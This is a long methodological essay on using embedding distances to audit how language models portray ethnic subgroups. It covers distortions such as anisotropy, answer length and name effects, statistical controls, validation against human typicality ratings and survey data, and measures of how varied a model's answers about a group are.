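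Ono and colleagues recommend reporting raw and whitened results together, which seems right for subgroup audits too. If a ranking changes after whitening, it depends on the geometry of the space, and an auditor would need other evidence to decide which version to trust. The auditor also needs a large collection of other texts to estimate Σ, because 22 group names are too few to estimate how vectors with hundreds of dimensions usually vary.

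### Why a cosine can be arbitrary

A more basic objection, raised in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024), is that in some trained models the cosine between two items has no fixed value. The paper's example is a recommender system that learns a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

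Suppose a user's vector is (6, 2), film A's is (1, 1) and film B's is (1, −1). The predictions are 6 + 2 = 8 for A and 6 − 2 = 4 for B, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we triple the first number in every film's vector and divide the first number in every user's vector by three, the user becomes (2, 2), A becomes (3, 1) and B becomes (3, −1). The predictions are still 8 and 4, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. Doing the same to the second numbers instead would make it −0.8. The system recommends the same films in all three versions, so we can't tell from its predictions which cosine is correct.

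Developers usually add a training penalty that discourages large numbers, and this freedom to rescale depends on how they apply it. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, rescaling doesn't change the penalty, so the cosines are arbitrary. If it applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique, although Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

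Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but don't demonstrate it. One of their remedies is to train the model on cosine similarity. Sentence encoders are trained in a similar way, by comparing texts with one another. The objection is therefore more worrying for vectors taken from inside a model like BERT or GPT-2, which was trained to predict words. The objection doesn't show that the distances in the GPT-3.5 audit are arbitrary.

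### What carries over to whole answers

Name splitting and sparse contexts mainly distort label embeddings, where the group's name is most or all of the text. Anisotropy and arbitrary scaling are properties of the encoder, so they can affect embeddings of both names and answers. They can also affect topic shares, which usually depend on sentence embeddings, but not Kendall's tau, which doesn't use vectors.

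Answer length can also distort distances between embeddings of whole answers. Liu and Shu took 20,000 long Reddit comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 with DeBERTa, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. It barely changed with mpnet. The subjects and writers were the same at every length, so a group could look closer to the reference just because its answers are longer.

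Not every encoder has this problem. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no link between text length and its encoder's vectors strong enough to shift the cosine much. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the similarity between long texts' vectors mostly to changes of subject within each text. Passages made of randomly joined sentences had much more similar vectors than passages without such shifts. If that is right, health answers are particularly prone to the problem, because a numbered list of conditions changes the subject with every item. The GPT-3.5 audit embedded sentences separately, so it should be less affected than an audit that embeds complete answers.

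A shared format can also bring two texts closer together than a shared subject does. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) grouped texts on 21 policy subjects from sources such as newspapers and summaries of congressional bills, and the groups partly reflected the source instead of the subject. When they removed the information that a linear classifier could use to identify the source, the groups matched the subjects better with all ten encoders. With MiniLM, the encoder used in the GPT-3.5 audit, a score for how closely each group of newspaper and bill texts kept to one subject rose from 0.35 to 0.51. So if a chatbot answered in lists for one subgroup and in paragraphs for another, the difference in format would add to the distance between them.

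The third weakness is the group's name, which an answer may repeat many times. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) made 20 versions of each of a set of film and book plot summaries by replacing the names of people and countries. Because the plots didn't change, the similarity between versions should have been near 1. With MiniLM, it averaged 0.71 for films and 0.69 for books, and the best of 14 encoders reached only 0.89. Plot summaries contain many names, so the effect on health answers is probably smaller. Still, repeating "Hmong American" throughout an answer would give the label some influence on the answer's vector, and any distortion caused by the label's rarity would carry over.

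### Controls

**Masking the group's name.** The auditor replaces every "Korean American" or "Asian American" in the answers with the same neutral phrase, such as "this group", and embeds the answers again. Two answers that differed only in the name now have a distance of exactly 0, so any remaining distance comes from other words. Manchanda and Shivaswamy deleted names from ten sets of paragraphs they had designed to mislead encoders. Before the deletion, MiniLM almost always gave a higher similarity score to a paragraph with the same names than to one with the same meaning, and afterwards the reverse was almost always true.

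Masking doesn't remove indirect clues, such as a mention of Seoul or a particular language. Deleting those clues too could remove useful advice, such as how to find an interpreter. Masking also doesn't work for label embeddings, because masking the label leaves nothing to compare.

If subgroups rank in the same order across encoders that differ in training and anisotropy, the ranking is unlikely to be a quirk of one encoder. Liu and Shu found that even the direction of text length's effect on similarity can vary between encoders. On answers from Stack Exchange, similarity rose with length in DeBERTa, fell with length up to about 40 words in mpnet, and hardly changed in BGE. Agreement between encoders doesn't rule out a frequency effect, though, because encoders trained on similar text may all have seen little about the same small groups. Repeating the audit with several prompts tests whether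 the ranking depends on how the question is worded.

Including some labels that should not be close to the reference category also helps. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) found cases where both stereotype words and neutral words were close to a group's name. Similarly, if "Norwegian American" is as close to "Asian American" as "Hmong American" is, we can learn little about Asian Americans from the Hmong distance.

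**Shuffled labels.** Random error makes distances too long on average, because an error in either direction moves two identical averages apart. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, show that the expected squared Euclidean distance between two estimated averages is

true squared distance + the sum of the error variances across all dimensions

Suppose the answers for two groups have the same true average, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.02 in each of 400 dimensions. The expected squared distance is then 400 × 0.02² = 0.16, so the measured distance is about 0.4. With four times as many answers, it falls to about 0.2. A subgroup whose answers vary more has a noisier average, so it tends to look further away even with the same number of answers.

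To estimate how much distance chance alone produces, the auditor pools the answers for "Korean American" and "Asian American", randomly assigns them to two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance between the groups. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often shuffled answers are as far apart as the real ones. If this rarely happens, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The cause could still be answer length or format, because shuffling tends to even those out between the groups too.

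Liu and Shu used a related test to isolate the effect of length. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike relative to liberals' comments after late 2022. When the researchers replaced each comment with a random one that resembled it only in length, 81% of that effect remained. An auditor could run the same test by replacing each answer with one of similar length, drawn at random from all the subgroups.

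Splitting the answers gives a minimum distance for comparison and can also remove the upward bias in the squared distance. The auditor divides each group's answers into two halves, calculates the difference between the subgroup and the reference in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences. Suppose the true difference is zero, but one half gives (0.3, −0.1) and the other gives (−0.1, −0.2). The usual method averages them to (0.1, −0.15) and gets a squared distance of 0.0325. The dot product is −0.03 + 0.02 = −0.01. A single result can be negative, but because the errors in the two halves are independent, the results average to zero over many splits of new data.

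The correction can be large. In a simulation from *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) with 768 dimensions, 300 texts and no true separation, the usual estimate of a related distance was 3.24, while a split-sample estimate was 0.50. The method works best for squared Euclidean distance. According to *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026), the method can't completely remove the bias from correlation distance, which is cosine distance after subtracting each vector's own mean.

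**Bootstrap intervals.** To see whether one subgroup is reliably closer to the reference category than another, the auditor draws a new set of answers at random from the originals, allowing repeats, then recalculates both distances and records the difference. The middle 95% of the differences from many such draws gives an approximate interval. If it includes zero, the auditor can't tell from the data which subgroup is closer. In the GPT-3.5 audit, each request produced ten answers. If answers to the same request resemble one another, the auditor should draw whole requests instead of individual answers, because treating the answers as independent would make the interval too narrow.

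Green and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for a single distance tend to be too wide when the true distance is small. They recommend the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time, although it has the same problem to a lesser degree. Neither method detects systematic distortion. If an encoder places long answers too close together, it will do so in every resample, so the interval can be narrow around the wrong distance.

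## Whether distances match human judgments and real group differences

An auditor who has ruled out chance, answer length and rare names still doesn't know whether the distances match anything outside the model. If the auditor takes a short distance from "Asian American" to mean that people see a subgroup as typical of the category, the distances should match people's typicality ratings. They should match measured differences between the groups if the auditor takes a short distance to mean that the groups are actually similar. Researchers have tested for both kinds of match, though mostly with birds, furniture and survey respondents rather than the subgroups in the GPT-3.5 audit.

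### Is "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models against three sets of human typicality ratings from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. For each item, such as "robin", they calculated the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for the category's name, "bird". This is the same calculation as measuring reference distance with label embeddings, with "bird" in place of "Asian American". They then calculated the rank correlation between the cosine similarities and the human ratings.

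The table gives results for six of the models. The vectors come from the input layer, which holds fixed vectors for words and word fragments, regardless of context.

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
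| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Most of the models were decoders, which write text one word at a time, as chatbots do. On the largest set of items, only three of the 25 decoders with published results had a correlation above 0.15, and none exceeded 0.17. BERT's 0.38 is for the smallest set, where chance has a large effect. Another model's correlation of 0.28 on that set wasn't statistically significant.

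These correlations can be converted into accuracy on a guessing task. Suppose someone tries to pick the more typical of two items by always choosing the one closer to the category's name. If the scores follow a bell curve, this person would be right about 55% of the time at a correlation of 0.15 and about 63% of the time at 0.38, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The same models were much better at sorting items into categories. Shani and colleagues clustered the vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. At each model's best layer, the average score was about 0.55. They also report an average of 0.45 for the input layer, but a table in their appendix lists far lower input-layer scores, from 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT and close to 0 for Llama 3.1. The claim that models recover human categories is therefore better supported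 for the deeper layers.

At those deeper layers, however, the match with typicality was usually even weaker, with BERT's correlations falling to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. So a model can place robins and penguins among the birds without placing robins nearer the centre. In the same way, a model's vectors could correctly group Hmong and Korean Americans with other Asian Americans even if their distances from "Asian American" were a poor guide to which subgroup people find more typical.

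The study's text describes similarity to the category's name, but the captions of its results tables describe similarity to the centroid, the average of the category's members. An auditor would get different reference distances from these two methods. The captions also say that higher human scores mean less typical items, which would make a positive correlation a sign of disagreement. The researchers treat positive correlations as agreement, so they probably reversed the scale first.

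The study also didn't include sentence encoders like MiniLM, which are trained specifically to compare texts. These encoders might do better, since CLIP's text encoder, which was trained to match captions with pictures by comparing vectors, had the highest score on the smallest set.

### Probabilities do somewhat better

The weak results could be due to the distance measure rather than the models. Misra and colleagues tested typicality without vectors by giving each model an incomplete sentence, such as "A robin is a", and recording the probability it assigned to "bird" as the next word. A model that has learned which birds are typical should assign "bird" a higher probability after "robin" than after "penguin".

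The correlations between the models' probabilities and Rosch's 1975 ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. The models included versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In Shani and colleagues' study, cosine similarities from those two families were almost unrelated to nearly the same list of ratings, but Word2Vec's reached a correlation of 0.35, so probabilities don't always match human ratings better than distances do. Some of the agreement also seems to come from familiar phrases, since a simple program that counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did almost as well as several of the smaller models.

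Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated this test on 50 copies of each model, randomly switching off about a tenth of the units in each copy. The overall correlations were lower than for the original models, so testing a single model probably exaggerates the effect. Typicality explained the most variation in probability, up to about 20%, in categories whose items appeared more than 60,000 times on average in BERT's training text. The effect may therefore be weaker for small ethnic subgroups, whose names appear much less often.

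Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) used narrower categories in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*. They had 365 Italian speakers list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses. They checked whether a sentence like "X is a type of glass" was more predictable to a model when X was the kind that came to people's minds most readily than when it was the kind that came least readily. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, 73% correct in categories with five or fewer kinds. It was correct 61% of the time in categories with more than ten.

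Asking a model directly for typicality ratings produced the strongest agreement with human judgments. According to Pedrotti and colleagues' review of earlier work, a 2024 study found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. ChatGPT is also a more capable model than BERT or GPT-2, so the method may not fully explain the stronger agreement. Still, an auditor who wants to know which subgroups a model treats as typically Asian American could try asking it before measuring embedding distances, although a chatbot might refuse to rank ethnic groups.

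### From furniture to people

All of these studies used categories such as birds, furniture and tools, not social groups. Goh and McCue found that people's idea of a typical Asian person differs between the United States and Britain, and it is unclear whether results for furniture carry over to a category like that.

Published results allow a very small check. Vinluan and colleagues' participants imagined the Chinese student as the most typically Asian in appearance, followed by the Filipino student and then the Indian student. In the GPT-3.5 audit, Chinese answers were also the closest of the three to "Asian American" on all four measures. Kendall's tau gives the same full order as the participants, but cosine distance, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Euclidean distance rank Indian answers second and Filipino answers third.

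This is barely evidence either way, because a random ordering of three groups would match people's ordering one time in six, and the participants judged appearance while the answers were about health.

### Do groups that disagree more lie further apart?

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared distances inside Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, with real differences in opinion from 15 rounds of Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Robbani divided the respondents into 169 groups of at least 30 people, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29.

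In representational similarity analysis, the researcher makes two tables of the distances between every pair of groups, one from a survey of the groups' opinions and one from the model, and calculates the rank correlation between them. A high correlation means that groups with very different opinions tend to be far apart in the model too.

For the survey table, Robbani used the Wasserstein distance, which measures what share of one group's answers would have to move, and how far, to match another group's. Suppose one group is split evenly between "agree" and "neutral", and another between "agree" and "disagree". Half of the answers must move one step, so the distance is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the first group's "neutral" answers were "strongly disagree", because the distance doesn't record the direction of the move. If everyone in one group agreed and everyone in the other disagreed,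 it would be 2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options, so it can't distinguish a shift of one step from a shift of several.

To build the model's table, Robbani gave the model short descriptions of a survey respondent with two attributes, such as being aged 30 to 49 and a Democrat. Robbani then took the vector at the last word and calculated cosine distances. With this standard method, the correlation with the survey was about 0.17 across all groups. It was about 0.50 for groups defined by age and party, but 0.07 for groups defined by race and religion, which was not statistically significant.

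The overall correlation can also mislead an auditor who tries to correct the vectors. Subtracting the direction that all the vectors shared, a remedy for anisotropy, raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30 but lowered it within each of the three types of group that Robbani checked. The overall correlation rose because the correction put different types of group on a similar scale.

The model also did not reliably identify a group's nearest neighbours. Of the five groups closest to a given group in the model, 35% to 48% were also among the five with the most similar opinions, depending on the type. That is about twice the rate expected by chance, but it would still be risky to use the model to say which group is closest to another.

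### Looking for a better place to measure

The standard vector combines the output of many parts of the model, so useful information in one part can get lost. Robbani therefore repeated the comparison for each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, small components that pass information between words.

With so many heads, the best one will do well by chance. When Robbani shuffled the groups' labels, the best head still reached at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group, in one shuffle out of 20. To avoid this, Robbani chose the best head using three wordings of the description and tested it on a fourth, or chose it using half of the groups and tested it on the other half. These are the "held-out" results in the table.

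The distances might reflect only the words in the descriptions. "Some college" and "college graduate" are worded similarly, and people with those levels of education may also have similar opinions. As a baseline, Robbani embedded the words for each group's attributes with MiniLM and compared the resulting distances with the survey.

| Attributes that define the groups | Words alone (MiniLM) | Standard vector, best layer | Best attention head, held-out |
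|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21–0.32 |

The standard vectors in this table do better than 0.07 for race and religion because Robbani averaged them over four wordings and chose the best layer. Even so, for race and religion and for education and income, the words alone matched the survey about as well as any representation inside Mistral-7B.

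The words explain only part of the match. One attention head performed well for every type of group, and after Robbani removed the part the words could explain, its correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.59 for five of the six types. For the sixth, race and religion, it was 0.23, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Race and religion also had the weakest results in a second family of models, Qwen3-8B and two versions of it with extra training.

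The baseline also tests label embeddings with the encoder from the GPT-3.5 audit. For the three types that include race, the correlations with real differences in opinion ranged from 0.21 to 0.31. The distances between names therefore contain some information about real differences, but not enough to rank individual groups with confidence. An auditor who found a correlation of 0.30 inside a large model would also need to check whether the group names alone could produce it.

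### A realistic map that hardly affects the answers

Robbani also tested whether the model used this information when it answered. Each prompt described a person and asked a multiple-choice opinion question, and Robbani recorded the probability of each answer letter. The predictions differed from the survey by about 0.37 on average, and replacing the whole description, for example turning a young Democrat into an older Republican, changed that error by only 0.004. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 differed from people aged 50 to 64 by 11 percentage points, but changing the description moved the prediction by 1.7 points.

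A model's internal distances can therefore reflect differences between groups that its answers mostly miss. An auditor who looked only at the best attention head would find age groups and parties arranged fairly realistically, and might conclude that the model represents them well. But a user who asked the model for a group's opinions would get nearly the same prediction whichever group they named.

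Part of the explanation may be that the arrangement changes once the prompt contains a question. One head's correlation with the survey fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and it also fell for four of the other five types. It rose only for race and religion, from 0.33 to 0.49. Distances computed from a short description of a group may therefore be a poor guide to the model's vectors when it answers.

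Chatbots may still respond to the groups people mention, despite this result. Robbani measured the probabilities of answer letters, not written answers, and in the GPT-3.5 audit the lists of health conditions clearly changed with the subgroup. A version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions responded slightly more, with a change equal to 3.9% of its error. The result is mainly a reason not to use label embeddings, or any other distance inside a model, as a substitute for reading its answers.

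### The same facts with a different framing

Measuring the answers themselves avoids this problem, but the embeddings of two answers can be close even if the answers present a group very differently. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, including the Hmong, whom the Chinese government classifies as Miao. They asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 eleven open questions about each people, in English and in Chinese, to see how often the answers treated these cross-border peoples as minorities of a single country.

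One of DeepSeek's Chinese answers, for example, introduced the Wa as one of China's ethnic minorities and described their culture at length without mentioning Wa State in Myanmar. Sun and colleagues found this or a related pattern in 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese answers and 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English ones.

These findings are based on scores from an AI judge, which rated every answer from 4 to 12. Answers earned points for describing cross-border ties, shared culture and the legitimacy of belonging to more than one nation, and for treating the community as the subject. One annotator from each community, trained in ethnology, independently scored 16 answers. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with theirs (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

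Sun and colleagues used embedding distance only as a supplement, because answers can cover similar topics while organising the same facts differently. They measured the cosine distance between the Chinese and English answers to each question. Peoples whose answers differed more between the two languages tended to get lower framing scores. All four correlations, one for each combination of model and language, were negative, and the two for English answers were statistically significant.

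This is some of the most favourable evidence that embedding distance can track the quality of a description. It is still weak, because there were only nine peoples, the researchers didn't correct for running four tests, and the distance could also reflect answer length. The comparison is also easier to interpret than a distance from a reference category. Both answers were about the same people, so a large distance couldn't come from a real difference between groups, as it could when an auditor compares Hmong answers with Asian American answers.

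Testing the models' factual knowledge would not have caught the problem either. Sun and colleagues also asked the models yes-or-no questions about the same cross-border ties. Open answers scored 8.50 on average when the model had answered the matching question correctly and 8.35 when it hadn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. One model answered yes when asked whether the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, but wrote that they had no connection when asked to describe that culture.

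### What a direct validation would need

No one appears to have published a test of whether distance from a broad category predicts how well a model represents a subgroup. The closest studies look at pairs of groups. Robbani knew of no earlier work that compared how groups are arranged inside a model with real survey answers. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also compares disagreement between groups of people with the separation between the same groups in a model, using tasks such as moral dilemmas.

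A model can match the true distances well across all pairs of groups and still misorder the distances from the reference category, because few pairs include that category. The 22 groups in the GPT-3.5 audit form 231 pairs, and only 21 of them include "Asian American". Suppose the true distances from a reference category, Norlander, to its subgroups Coast, Hill and Lake are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the true distances between the subgroups are 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15. A model gets the distances between subgroups right but gives 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10 for the distances from Norlander. The rank correlation across all six pairs is still high, at 0.77, even though the model has reversed the subgroups' order of closeness to Norlander.

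A direct test would need a score for each subgroup that doesn't depend on embeddings. For health answers, medical reviewers could rate the answers for each subgroup without knowing the distances. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues already had the answers and the distances, so they mainly lacked these ratings. To test typicality instead, a researcher could compare the distances with people's ratings, such as those Goh and McCue collected for 12 Asian subgroups.

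The reviewers' scores must also be sensitive to differences between groups. Robbani trained a simple program to predict each group's survey answers from the vectors inside Mistral-7B. For groups defined by age and party, the program's average error was 0.211, compared with 0.300 for the model's own answers. But predicting that each group would answer like the average of the other groups, with no information about the group itself, gave an error of only 0.133. If reviewers mostly reward general health advice, a model could similarly score well for every subgroup without saying anything specific to any of them.

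The small number of subgroups is another difficulty. With 21 subgroups, a rank correlation must be above roughly 0.43 to be statistically significant, and with 12 it must be almost 0.6. A researcher could add subgroups from other broad categories, such as Latino or Black Americans, but should calculate the correlation separately within each category. In Robbani's data, distances between groups of different types were misleading, even though distances within some types worked well.

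The researcher should choose the encoder, layer and formula before seeing the reviewers' scores, or test them on new subgroups, to avoid picking a combination that matches the scores only by chance. The test should also include simpler predictors, such as answer length, how often people write a subgroup's name and the distance between the names alone. If any of these predicts the scores equally well, the researcher has little reason to calculate the reference distance.

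Finally, the researcher would need an estimate of how much each subgroup differs from the category. Answers close to "Asian American" might score higher only because the subgroups they describe have much the same health risks as the category, so general advice suits them. Distance would then predict quality in that sample, but moving the Hmong answers closer to the reference could still make them worse. To test whether closeness itself improves answers, the researcher could compare several models' answers for the same subgroup, since its actual risks are the same across models.

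## How varied the answers for a subgroup are

A subgroup's distance from "Asian American" wouldn't show how much the answers for that subgroup differ from one another, even if it matched real differences between people. A model could write the same paragraph for every Korean American, or a wide range of paragraphs whose embeddings have the same average, and the cosine distance from the "Asian American" average would be identical. Researchers call a model's tendency to write much the same thing about every member of a group "flattening" or "homogenization."

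### What averaging discards

Suppose an auditor rescales the vectors of m answers, v₁ to vₘ, to length 1 and averages them into v̄. The squared length of the average is

‖v̄‖² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ · vⱼ

The right-hand side is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If all the answers are identical, the average has a length of 1. If their embeddings point in different directions, they partly cancel out and the average is shorter. The length of the average therefore measures how alike the answers are, but cosine distance discards this information by dividing by the length.

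For example, group A's two answers have the vectors (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), and group B's have (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The averages are (0.96, 0) and (0.6, 0). They point the same way, so the two groups are at the same cosine distance from any reference category. The averages' squared lengths are 0.92 for A and 0.36 for B, because A's answers are nearly the same (a cosine similarity of 0.84) and B's are very different (−0.28).

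The Euclidean distance between two averages depends on their lengths, but it doesn't show which one is longer. If the reference category's average is (0.8, 0), A is 0.16 away and B is 0.20 away. An auditor couldn't tell from those distances that A's answers are less varied than the reference answers and B's are more varied. An auditor who has already calculated the averages could report their lengths with almost no extra work.

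### Measures of variety

The simplest measure is the number of distinct items, such as the health conditions named in a group's answers. This count gives a condition named once the same weight as one named 900 times. It also grows with the number of answers. A condition that appears in 1% of answers has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers, and is almost certain to appear in 1,000.

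Simpson's index and entropy use the share pᵢ of each item:

Simpson's index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Simpson's index is the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next item, and some researchers divide it by its maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares a group whose answers are split equally among four conditions with a group whose answers mostly concern one of the four.

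| Measure | Shares of 0.25 each | Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct items | 4 | 4 |
| Simpson's index | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.00 | 1.36 |

These measures require someone to sort the answers into items first. Mean pairwise distance avoids this step by comparing the answers' embeddings. It is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of different answers.

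The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, also uses embeddings, but estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. The auditor puts the similarities between n texts into an n-by-n table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, then add up to 1 and can be treated like shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two identical texts have a score of 1, the same as a single text. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.38 texts, while a similarity of 0.2 gives eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.4 and a score of about 1.96.

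The Vendi score can distinguish between sets of texts that have the same mean pairwise distance. Suppose two of three texts are identical and the third has a similarity of 0 to both. The mean distance is 2/3 and the Vendi score is 1.89. If instead every pair has a similarity of 1/3, the mean distance is still 2/3, but the score is 2.70 because no text duplicates another.

Both measures depend on the encoder. At the average similarities that Liu and Shu measured, two random Reddit comments would count as 1.18 texts with DeBERTa and 1.99 with mpnet, so scores can only be compared if they come from the same encoder.

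### Variety within an answer and between answers

A model might give equal space to the same five conditions in every answer, or it might discuss only one condition per answer, with each of the five coming up equally often. An auditor who pools all the text gets a Simpson's index of 0.8 in both cases, although a user who reads a single answer would see all five conditions in the first case and only one in the second.

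If every answer has equal weight, the pooled index splits exactly into two parts:

pooled index = average index within answers + variety between answers

The last term is the average, over all answers, of Σ (share in the answer − pooled share)². It is 0 when every answer covers all five conditions and 0.8 when each answer covers only one. The two terms add up to 0.8 in both cases.

If someone asks a health question only once, they see one answer, so variety within that answer matters more to them than variety between answers. Variety between answers affects how a model portrays the group across all its users. The two kinds of variety can differ, as they did for the Burmese answers in the GPT-3.5 health audit.

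### More uniform stories about minority groups

Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of lower-status groups as more alike than members of higher-status groups. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested GPT-3.5 for the same bias. In July 2023 they asked it for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each group in each of 13 formats, such as a biography or a horror story, for a total of 52,000. They then embedded the texts with BERT and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts written from the same prompt.

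Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.33 means that a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations.

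The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice". GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often for the minority groups, which partly explains why their texts were more alike. But the difference remained when Lee and colleagues compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other things.

The racial differences appeared with all six alternative combinations of encoder and layer tested, so they are probably not specific to BERT. The gender differences were less stable. Among Asian and White Americans, women's texts were more alike than men's with some encoders and less alike with others. The statistical tests treat nearly 13 million pairs of texts as independent observations, although each text belongs to 499 pairs, so the paper's margins of error are too small.

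A possible explanation for the bias is that the models spread their probability less widely over possible next words when they write about minority groups. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain* (2025) measured this spread in six models as they wrote stories about four groups defined by race and gender, and found that it did not account for the bias.

Lee and colleagues guessed that smaller groups might get even more uniform texts, since models are trained on less text about them. The health audit's long combined lists for Hmong and Burmese Americans don't fit that guess, though listing health conditions and writing a short story are very different tasks.

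### Model answers compared with people's answers

Comparing texts about one group with texts about another doesn't show whether either set is as varied as it should be. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States as a benchmark. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, some participants were members of the group and answered as themselves, while others were non-members who imitated a member. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions in the role of a member. The questions covered subjects such as immigration and what it is like to belong to the group, and members, imitators and each model gave 100 answers to each one.

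The researchers removed explicit identity words and measured variety in four ways:

- the share of one- and two-word phrases in an answer that appear in fewer than 5% of the other answers
- the mean pairwise cosine distance between embeddings
- the total variance of the embeddings
- how many points on a five-point scale, such as from liberal to conservative, the 100 answers cover

On nearly every measure, for nearly every group, the models' answers were less varied than people's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on the scale. The models' answers about being non-binary often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, but one non-binary participant used both he/him and they/them pronouns, a complication absent from the models' answers.

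The four measures provide less independent support than they seem to. If embeddings have length 1, the usual sample estimate of their total variance equals their mean pairwise cosine distance. The result for the five-point scale may also be partly an artefact, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. The phrase measure has neither problem and also showed flattening.

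Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also tested whether the models' answers were closer to members' own answers or to outsiders' imitations of members. On the question about what it is like to belong to the group, they made 24 comparisons for each identity, using six measures of similarity and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and answered a question about immigration, for example, its answer focused on not being able to see images of crowds at the border.

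An outsider's view of a subgroup can be both uniform and wrong, so uniformity and accuracy need separate measures. Prompting the models with a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "a Black man" often brought their answers closer to those of Black participants, but differences remained.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly confirmed that models flatten groups, and have shown that the amount depends on how the prompt describes the person.

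Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models write self-descriptions as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. They varied the prompt's format, for example by telling the model "You are a Hispanic woman" or by presenting the same facts as an interview, and compared explicit labels with names like "Ms. Garcia". Self-descriptions varied least for non-binary personas, as measured by mean pairwise distance, and varied less for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas than for other racial groups. Men's self-descriptions were among the most varied. The published scores are relative to each model's own range, so they rank the groups but don't show how large the differences are.

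The interview format and names reduced stereotypes and disparities between groups. A model's apparent tendency to flatten a subgroup may therefore partly reflect the label in the prompt, and an auditor who uses only one wording can't separate the label's effect from the model's. Lutz and colleagues also found that the small OLMo-2-7B simulated the groups best, outperforming the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

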